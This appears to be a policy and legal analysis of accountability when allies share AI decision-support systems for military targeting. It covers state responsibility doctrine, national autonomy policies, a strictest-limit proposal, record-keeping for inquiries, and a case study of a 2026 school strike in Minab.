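The allies disagree about the Mosul strike. Dutch investigators visited the site and interviewed witnesses, and the ministry offered payments to the next of kin. The American command still classifies the report of civilian deaths as "non-credible", citing a lack of information. If a shared AI system were trained on such records, its data could label the same strike as both a success and an error, depending on which ally supplied the record.

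### Responsibility when several states contribute

The state whose aircraft drops the bomb is responsible for its own breaches of the law. Three sets of rules, none written with AI in mind, determine whether the states that helped are also responsible.

#### Aid or assistance

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice found in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds all states. According to the Commission's commentary, the helping state must also intend to facilitate the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether intent is a separate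 requirement or knowledge is enough.

Suppose one ally supplies a picture of trucks in a yard, and a second ally bombs them without making checks it could easily have made. The supplier is probably not responsible if it had no reason to expect this. If the same thing happens three times and the supplier keeps sending pictures, it will be much harder for it to plead ignorance.

Article 16 works badly when the supplier is at fault. Suppose an ally supplies a model that it knows mistakes drilling rigs for launchers, but doesn't disclose the problem. The attacking state tests the model as well as it can, reasonably relies on it and kills a rig's crew. The attack may well have been lawful, since commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them. If so, the supplier did not assist a wrongful act, and Article 16 doesn't apply to it, even though it was the only state that could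 have prevented the deaths.

A target recommendation may fall under a more direct rule, the duty to take precautions in Additional Protocol I, which applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. An ally whose officers choose the target and prepare the target file is arguably planning the attack, even if another ally's aircraft carries it out, while an ally that only supplied a general-purpose model months earlier is not.

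#### NATO's own responsibility

The Commission produced similar articles for international organisations in 2011, but their standing as customary law is less settled. NATO can be responsible for the conduct of its own staff, for example if its agency installs a model despite a known fault. When a member lends forces to an organisation, their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over it. Members keep caveats and red cards to avoid handing over full control, so the lending state will usually remain responsible, though in some cases both may be.

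Victims would struggle to enforce any of this against NATO. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, and NATO has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. That court and the European Court of Human Rights both rejected claims against NATO members over the 1999 bombing of Serbia on jurisdictional grounds.

#### The duty to ensure respect

Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions in all circumstances. The ICRC interprets this to mean that a state must not help others violate the conventions and must do what it reasonably can to prevent and stop violations by others. The United States rejects the second part and does not accept a legal duty to make other countries comply.

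The broader reading would matter a great deal for AI suppliers, because they could be held responsible for what they should have done beforehand, without proof that they knowingly helped. The table applies each set of rules to the three kinds of contribution.

| What the ally supplies | Aid or assistance (Article 16) | NATO's responsibility | Common Article 1, as the ICRC reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
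| Data | Unlikely, unless it knows the recipient will use the data in an unlawful attack | Possible if NATO staff removed a warning before passing the data on | Ask how the recipient uses the data, and stop supplying it for attacks if violations are likely |
| A model | Hard to establish, because the model serves many attacks and its maker rarely knows about any one of them | Possible if a NATO body installed it despite a known fault | Disclose known weaknesses, and withdraw support from a user who ignores them |
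| A target recommendation | Most likely of the three, because it concerns one attack | Possible if a NATO headquarters made it or effectively controlled the attack | Hand over the evidence, and ask whether the recipient verified the target |

National courts have been cautious. In a case described in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*, a Dutch court held that the state was not liable for strikes by other coalition members, because a single state carries out each bombardment. The claimants had to present concrete facts suggesting Dutch involvement, while the court let the state withhold documents. Völkerrechtsblog's *Dutch Court of Appeal Recognizes a Serious Risk of Genocide in Gaza* (2025) describes a November 2025 ruling by The Hague's Court of Appeal. The court confirmed that serious violations of the law of war were occurring in Gaza, but rejected every specific demand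 against the Dutch state, including a halt to military exports.

An ally that supplies data or software is therefore unlikely to face a judgment over how others use it. If the allies want suppliers to answer for known faults, they will have to agree to that themselves. The simplest way is a written duty for suppliers to disclose a model's known weaknesses to every ally that acts on its output.

### German and American policy on force

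*The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) compares German and American policies on autonomous weapons to show how far the allies diverge. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that official guidance describes as deliberately flexible. The United States also rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", although NATO's own researchers use it.

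The American and German policies are closer than they sound. A weapon over which a commander exercises some judgement could satisfy both, and the American directive requires rigorous tests and review by senior officials. The German text is weak evidence of current rules, because a coalition agreement isn't law and the government that signed this one left office in 2025. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

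Allies' rules for decision support differ in what a person must do before deciding. One ally may count a click as human judgement, while another may require that someone has looked at the picture. Written policies on weapons don't settle this, and allies may discover the difference only when they look at the same target together.

### The strictest-limit proposal

Oktenli asks whose rule applies when allies share a system but set different conditions for using force. Responsibility might lie with the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors found the target or the commander whose settings fixed the threshold, and nobody assigns it in advance. He fears that a cautious country will learn afterwards that it took part in a strike its own rules prohibited.

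He proposes that each participating state declare its limits in a form that software can read. The shared system would then apply the strictest declared limit and record which one it applied. The allies would rehearse disagreements in their exercises. He had autonomous systems in mind, but the idea may suit decision support better, because a person there usually has time to deal with an objection.

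In an invented example, three allies take part in the decision about the eleven trucks:

| Subject | Ally A | Ally B | Ally C | Limit the system applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | A model's label and one independent source | A person has examined the original picture | A model's label and one independent source | All of these |
| Greatest age of the picture | 12 hours | 6 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
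| Expected civilian deaths that require a call to the capital | More than five | Any | More than two | Any |

Ally B has the strictest rule on civilian deaths, and ally C has the strictest rule on how old the picture can be. The system has to combine their limits and is therefore stricter than any of the three allies alone. Combined limits can also contradict each other. If one ally requires its pilot to see the target from close by and another forbids flying that low, no joint attack is possible.

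The rule would protect a cautious government from unknowingly taking part in an action it has forbidden. It would also force governments to write down what they require, which some may never have done. If the rule had existed in 2015, the Netherlands could have declared that it would not attack a target its own staff couldn't review. But the rule would not have protected Hawija if another country had been willing to bomb the factory alone.

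#### Speed

Following a strict limit takes time. If an intercepted call reveals that the trucks will fire on a town in ten minutes, there may be no fresh picture and no time to telephone a capital. The rule therefore needs an exception for immediate self-defence. A loose exception would defeat the rule because, as Oktenli notes, one ally may treat as routine self-defence what another treats as an attack needing permission. The allies could limit the exception to threats expected within a stated number of minutes, and require the commander to explain each use afterwards.

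#### Vetoes

An ally that supplies one picture could block an attack by everyone else, which seems to go too far. But if the commander can escape an ally's limit by deleting its contribution, she has a reason to remove the most careful ally's evidence from the file. A better arrangement would let her proceed without that ally's forces and data, provided she tells the ally and keeps any evidence it supplied that the target is civilian. The ally could then veto its own part in the attack, which is roughly what the red card already allows.

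#### Disclosure of national rules

Governments keep their rules on using force secret, sometimes even from allies, because an enemy can exploit them. If IS had known that one air force never bombed a building with a school next door, it could have put its factory next to a school. *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), an earlier article by Oktenli in Global Security Review, warns that adversaries could provoke allied systems and learn the rules from how they respond. It still suggests that allies could publish standardised profiles of what their systems may do. Publishing the exact thresholds, at least, looks unwise.

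The platform could instead keep each ally's limits encrypted and show the commander only that the attack is ruled out because the picture is too old, without naming the ally whose limit applies. Staff who ran enough trial cases could still work out the limits, so the platform would need to restrict and log such queries.

The strictest limit set by any ally is a good default for a shared decision-support system, with an exception for self-defence and a right for the other allies to proceed without one that objects. This default would not settle who is accountable, because a log of the limit the software applied does not identify the person who decided that a target met it. A headquarters still has to assign that decision to someone. Governments may also declare strict limits for their voters and waive them by telephone during a crisis, so the system should record every waiver and the official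 who gave it.

### What states have promised one another

NATO's six principles apply to all allies but set no thresholds. Several wider initiatives add commitments, mostly about how a military should prepare its people and systems.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Later summits took place in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The UN General Assembly has also begun to discuss military AI as a whole. The older talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons require consensus and largely leave out decision support.

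The newest proposal came from British Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who on 30 November 2026 called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact".

| Initiative | Who has joined | What it adds for decision support | Legal force |
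|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | 58 states by the end of 2024, including the United States and most allies, but not China or Russia | Training against automation bias, oversight by senior officials, methods that others can audit | None |
| REAIM summits | About 60 states in Seoul, including the United States; 35 of the 85 attending in A Coruña, without the United States or China | Shared principles on human responsibility, testing and training | None |
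| UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 | A large majority of states; Russia and North Korea voted against | Confirmation that international law covers military AI at every stage of its life | None of its own |
| Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | None so far |

The Political Declaration is the most useful of these to a headquarters because it is specific enough to check. For example, an inspector can ask whether analysts have had training on automation bias. But a government that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment, which may not deter a new government if its predecessor made the promise. The British proposal covers AI in general, and only seven of NATO's 32 members have their own seat in the G20.

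The drop in support between the Seoul and A Coruña summits on military AI is a warning sign because the allies split and the United States stayed out. The International Centre for Defence and Security (2026) attributes part of this split to a US presidential memorandum and a new Pentagon strategy that call for the military to adopt AI faster.

The rules that bind states are older and include the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I for the states that have joined it, and customary law. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a binding treaty, but it does not cover national defence. Allies can also bind themselves in smaller ways. A contract for a shared system can require disclosure of a model's faults, and a government can make its forces' part in a mission conditional on access to the evidence. These measures are more likely than another declaration to affect the next target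 file.

### Dependence on American models

The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that European governments can no longer safely assume, as they had, that American policy will stay within the principles the allies agreed, or that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States will continue to comply with them. It also argues that Europe needs its own advanced AI models to coordinate military operations without the United States.

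NATO already has some protection. It owns its data, and it controls software updates to NATO Maven, as Colonel David told AFCEA. It can also keep running a model installed on its own servers, even if the maker later changes its terms. But it can't force the maker to produce a better version, explain the training data or repair a fault that only the maker understands. A staff that has reorganised its work around one company's platform will also find it hard to refuse a new condition, even without a threat to cut off service.

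A French model can be as opaque to an Estonian analyst as an American one, so buying European models would not remove the ethical problem. If the French model mislabels more trucks, choosing it for the sake of independence could get people killed. Allies should compare the models on the same pictures and decide how much accuracy they would give up for a model they can inspect and replace.

Smaller allies can't build such models or test all of them alone, but they can share the testing. Five of them could each contribute a few hundred pictures with known contents from their own territory, and jointly employ a dozen people to run every new version against them. If the American model then mislabelled one in eight Latvian drilling rigs as a launcher, the Latvian red card holder would know that error rate before anyone asked her to approve a target.

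## Keeping records and investigating errors

Allies that test their models together will still sometimes attack the wrong place. If the eleven trucks turn out to have been drilling rigs and six men are dead, investigators have to find out what each person saw before the attack and how they responded. Much of that evidence disappears quickly. By the next morning the platform may have replaced the picture and corrected the label. Everyone involved will also know how the attack ended, which can change what they remember thinking.

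### What to record

An officer who wasn't there should be able to see what the commander saw, in the same order. That takes eight kinds of record:

| Record | Why an inquiry needs it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data and their dates | To establish what staff could have known, and how old it was | The database overwrites the old entry |
| Model version and settings | To test the same model again, and to check that its approval covered this use | The supplier replaces the model |
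| Prompt or query | "Which of these are launchers?" assumes that some of them are | The chat window deletes old conversations |
| Output | The same prompt may produce a different answer next time | The platform keeps only the finished report |
| Changes people made | To find out who removed "possibly" | Staff save only the last draft |
| Material opened and time spent | To judge whether anyone really checked | The log records only the final click |
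| Dissent and warnings | To establish who knew of a doubt and who overruled it | Someone raises it by telephone or in a separate program |
| Approval | To identify who decided, and on what grounds | Several people share one account |

The platform can save most of the record automatically, even for a force that attacks 1,000 targets a day. People need to write down only their reasons, their doubts and the checks they skipped. The record should include a copy of the data as well as a link, since a link to a live database shows the current entry, which may have changed since the decision.

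If each of the eight records survives 90 per cent of the time, and losses are independent, all eight will survive for only about 43 per cent of decisions (0.9⁸). A headquarters can find gaps in its records by picking a decision from three months ago and giving an officer from another section one day to reconstruct it.

Many systems already log approvals, but an approval alone proves little about how the decision was made. The entry "14.02, service number 0417, target approved" would be the same whether the person approving the target had studied the file for an hour or never opened it. It also doesn't record what the software left off their screen or who set their pace of work.

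Fuller records can also mislead, because staff who expect an inquiry may write "all feasible checks completed" on every file. Analysts may withhold doubts if recording them could harm their careers, so they should be able to record doubts without a supervisor's permission, and nobody should be able to delete them. An enemy who obtained the log could learn which sources a force has and how much evidence it requires. That is a good reason to restrict who can read the log and to have someone outside the chain of command hold a copy.

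### Secrecy and supplier control

An alliance's inquiry into the yard would need one ally's pictures, another's intercepted call and a third's cockpit video, and any of the three could refuse to release its evidence. Allies could agree beforehand on a small panel of cleared investigators from several countries, who would review all the evidence and publish what they could. If an ally still refused, the panel's report should at least state which evidence was missing.

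The supplier may control the rest of the evidence. It may have retired the model, treat the training data as a trade secret, or store logs in a form that only its own engineers can read. Those engineers would be explaining a failure for which their employer might be liable. A contract can address much of this by requiring the buyer to keep a sealed, working copy of every model version used in operations, and requiring the supplier to answer investigators' questions about those versions.

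### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval complex. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two American missiles hit the school, while the Associated Press, in The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), reports "at least one".

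Minab's prosecutor gave a final count of 156 dead, according to Crust News: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the pupils killed, although many reports say the school was for girls. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

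Iranian state media give higher figures, which news organisations report differently. The Associated Press reports 168 dead in total, while CNN reports 168 children and 14 adults. Some reporters may have mistaken a total for the number of children. In March, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, used 168 for pupils and adults together (OHCHR, 2026). A toll of about 156 has the best support, because it comes with a breakdown and nearly matches the separate count.

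#### What public evidence establishes

An American missile almost certainly hit the school. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door that day, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. According to Shalev, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The US government has still not formally accepted blame.

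Satellite pictures also show that the building had looked like a school for about ten years. In 2013 it was part of the same compound as the base, but by 2016 a fence separated the two. Just Security describes three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, but UN investigators found no evidence that this school had any military use.

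#### What anonymous officials told reporters

The explanations for the error come mostly from unnamed sources. In March, officials told The New York Times that the military's preliminary finding pointed to old data. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the American armed forces, still labelled the school as part of the base. CENTCOM officers reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking it against recent images. The officials thought a common human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

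In July, CNN's sources described warnings in two American targeting databases, MIDB and MARS, that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to Yuan's (2026) summary of the CNN report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed these warnings for "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing for more targets, and analysts updated the most urgent ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, leaving old entries in place for fixed sites that seemed less important.

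An analyst may have questioned the mistaken label by 2019, according to reporting cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the analyst's remark was recorded in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database, and several later reviews of the site left the database unchanged.

These accounts are consistent, but they are not all independent. The senators were repeating press reports, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Xinhua both rely on the same CNN story. A reader who counted each account as separate confirmation would make the same mistake as an analyst who counts one observation three times because three allies passed it on.

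#### The role of AI

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to American officials, the Maven Smart System helped to identify top-priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. This doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school as a target. Kaine's letter refers to "preselected lists of targets", so the building may have been on a list before any software ranked it.

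The most direct claim about AI comes from Bloomberg, which, according to Crust News, reported that the Pentagon's unreleased investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an "overreliance on AI". Crust News is summarising Bloomberg's account of a report the public can't read, and the summary does not explain how people relied on AI. Staff may have assumed that the platform had checked the dates. They may not have looked at the image because the software ranked the target highly. Or commanders may have accepted a list too long for anyone to verify because the software could produce it. In the last case, those who set the pace would be mainly responsible, and better-trained analysts would not have solved the problem.

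Overreliance on AI is compatible with the earlier accounts of human error, since people decide how far to rely on software. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) includes the view of a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That view is harder to reconcile with the reported facts. In the press accounts, people approved a fixed set of coordinates and a missile flew to them, which makes this a failure of decision support and of the data behind it.

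#### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) notes that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such accidents. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close it and cut the staff who worked on civilian harm. According to a September 2026 resolution to impeach Hegseth, he had moved to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements before the strike.

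Nobody has publicly shown that these cuts caused the error, and the DIA's label was wrong for years while the office still existed. But an employee whose job was to look for civilians near targets would have had a reason to open the December 2025 picture, in which CNN found people apparently playing in the schoolyard.

### The delayed review

The military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school, an official told the Associated Press in a reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After a strike, the military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that staff finished the first two within a week. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which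 Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon had opened a separate investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM, to replace the third stage. Replacing that stage had some merit, since the DIA would have been reviewing a mistake that began in its own database. But the DIA could have provided its analysis as evidence without deciding who was at fault.

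The investigating officer reportedly submitted a report in April. On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The official who spoke to CNN said the later delay was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved many potential missteps.

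The more serious problem is that CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to read the interviews with those involved, although American forces were still attacking Iran and could have used what the interviews revealed. After a crash, air forces often hold one inquiry to find the cause quickly and another to decide on punishment. A targeting headquarters could do the same. In this case, it could have told everyone who used the database within days that old entries for fixed sites were unsafe, without naming anyone.

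Analysts also had a reason to avoid the third stage. In 2025, a DIA assessment of this kind contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, it can't have encouraged his successors to volunteer for reviews that might produce unwelcome findings.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) relays the same plan. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report.

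### Who could have caught the error

If the press accounts are right, people had at least six chances to catch the mistake before the launch:

| Link | Who could have caught it | Record that would show this | Who could be held to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry, from 2016 | DIA analysts who reviewed the site | The date of each review and the pictures used | The official who had to keep entries current |
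| Doubt raised by 2019 | Anyone who read the analyst's note | The note, its readers and any reply | Whoever left the two systems unconnected |
| Target file | CENTCOM planners | The age of each source and any recent picture opened | The officer who validated the target |
| Platform | The officer who accepted it for this use | The software version and what it displayed, including any warning | That officer, and the supplier if it concealed a fault |
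| Warning | Senior commanders | Who saw it, who overrode it and why | The commander who overrode it |
| Pace | Pentagon leaders | Orders and messages setting deadlines and numbers | The leaders who set them |
| Launch | The crew, if they knew more than the coordinates | The information sent to the ship | Probably nobody on the crew |

The analyst who raised the doubt did the right thing, but an inquiry that looked only for names attached to the site might question that analyst first. The people who left two systems unconnected probably did not know that a school depended on their choice. Like whoever sets a detection threshold, they made a technical choice that determined what others would know.

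The warnings may have been less useful than they sound. If thousands of Iranian targets carried the same alert, it didn't help commanders tell a school from an empty depot, and they may have come to treat it as routine. A better design would block strikes on any fixed target with an old entry until a named person had recorded the date of the latest picture and what it showed.

This would have taken time, but it was possible. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a fresh look at each target took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts. The ten minutes is an assumption, and planners would have had to check more targets than they attacked. Still, the Schiff letter notes that the administration spent weeks planning the war. The building had been in place for ten years, and the attacker set the deadline for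 checking it.

### Criminal liability

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor generally has to prove a serious breach of the law of war and a guilty state of mind. Under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, intentionally attacking a civilian object is a crime. An officer who attacked a school while sincerely believing it was a barracks did not mean to attack a civilian object, even if the belief was careless.

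Courts distinguish between a negligent officer, who fails to notice a risk that a reasonable officer would have noticed, and a reckless one, who is aware of a substantial risk and goes ahead anyway. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The ICC's general rule requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have mostly read it as excluding recklessness.

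In September 2026, a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack that hit a school in Minab. It judged the failure to update the database and confirm the target to be more than "mere negligence". Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the mission's conclusion that the United States had attacked the building "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) describes the school as intentionally targeted. The missiles were aimed at that building, but the mission found recklessness, not a plan to kill children. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, and the State Department did not consider its report credible.

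The finding is serious, but a criminal court would need more, because "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission also wrote about what "the US" was aware of, and a state's knowledge can be spread over many people. One analyst apparently knew that the building was a school, commanders reportedly knew that the data were old, and planners knew where the missile would go. To convict one commander, a court would need proof of what that commander knew. A commander who was warned that an entry was out of date did not necessarily know that the building was probably civilian, though the warning makes ignorance much harder to excuse. The outcome could therefore depend on the records of who saw the warning and exactly what it said.

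Keeping ordinary negligence out of war crimes law makes allowance for soldiers who decide under pressure with poor information, and it reserves the stigma of a conviction for conduct far worse than carelessness. But it also lets an organisation protect its officers by keeping them ignorant. National military law can still punish negligence. American service members, for example, can face a court-martial for negligent dereliction of duty.

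Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the ICC. Iran could make a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, but that could also expose Iranian officials to prosecution. The same UN mission found that the Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity while suppressing protests.

#### Command responsibility

Commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. A prosecutor generally has to prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The ICC's rule for military commanders is slightly wider because it also covers those who "should have known".

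Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so negligent supervision alone is not enough. If each planner made an honest mistake, the commander had no crime to prevent, however badly she ran the headquarters. Software doesn't count as a subordinate. A commander who personally approved a target despite a warning would have to answer directly for her own decision.

Because commanders also have a duty to punish, a commander may become liable if she suppresses an inquiry's finding that a planner knowingly attacked a school. Delay alone would not make her liable.

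#### The attacker's own responsibility

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, even when they exceed their orders, and a court doesn't have to find any individual guilty first. If the United States failed to take feasible precautions before the attack, it broke the law even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed such a failure. The argument is strong because the school had been visible from space for so long. An error that no feasible check would have revealed might not involve a breach.

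A state that breaks the law owes full reparation, which can include money, an acknowledgement and an apology. Getting a court to order reparation is difficult. The treaty that allowed the International Court of Justice to hear Iran's case about its oil platforms ended in 2019, and no other court clearly has the power to decide such a claim against the United States.

### Discipline, compensation and inquiries

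Most errors that kill civilians therefore never lead to a criminal trial, so other remedies are needed. Two older American mistakes show what these remedies can achieve. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. American databases did not contain the embassy's correct location, and an intelligence officer who doubted the target tried to stop the attack but failed. The case is similar to Minab. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people.

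| Remedy | What it can achieve | Main weakness | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Punishes carelessness that isn't a crime | Often falls on junior staff, in secret | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six over Belgrade; the military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz |
| Compensation | Helps survivors without a finding of guilt | A government may pay instead of explaining | The United States paid $4.5 million to the Belgrade victims and $28 million for the embassy |
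| Parliamentary inquiry | Can question ministers about pace, staffing and budgets | Depends on a willing majority and access to secrets | The Dutch parliament learned of its country's role in Hawija from journalists |
| Published findings | Let victims, other forces and allies learn the cause | The force may leave out what embarrasses it | The military released a redacted Kunduz report of some 3,000 pages |

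Discipline works best when it reaches the person with the most influence over the error. In the Minab case, reprimanding a planner would be easy, but if commanders overrode a warning under pressure from above, the reprimand would only teach other planners to expect blame. Compensation is hard to arrange between two countries at war without diplomatic relations, but a neutral state or the Red Cross could pass on the money. Survivors should not have to wait for investigators to agree on a cause.

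Members of Congress have asked for answers about the Iran school strike since March. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that some two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account in July, but their party was in the minority and could not compel one. Outsiders can do part of the investigation. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the research group spent months recording the names and ages of the dead from open sources. But outsiders cannot recover a warning shown on a classified system or find out who dismissed it.

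Published findings should come before the other remedies, because without an account of the cause, nobody can tell whether a reprimand went to the right person or whether a new procedure would have saved the school. The American military published its Kunduz report within seven months, and more than nine months have passed since Minab. NATO's operational command has a version of the same platform, so its officers need to know what "overreliance on AI" meant in this case. The Pentagon could explain this in a few pages, with names and sources removed, before deciding who should be punished.
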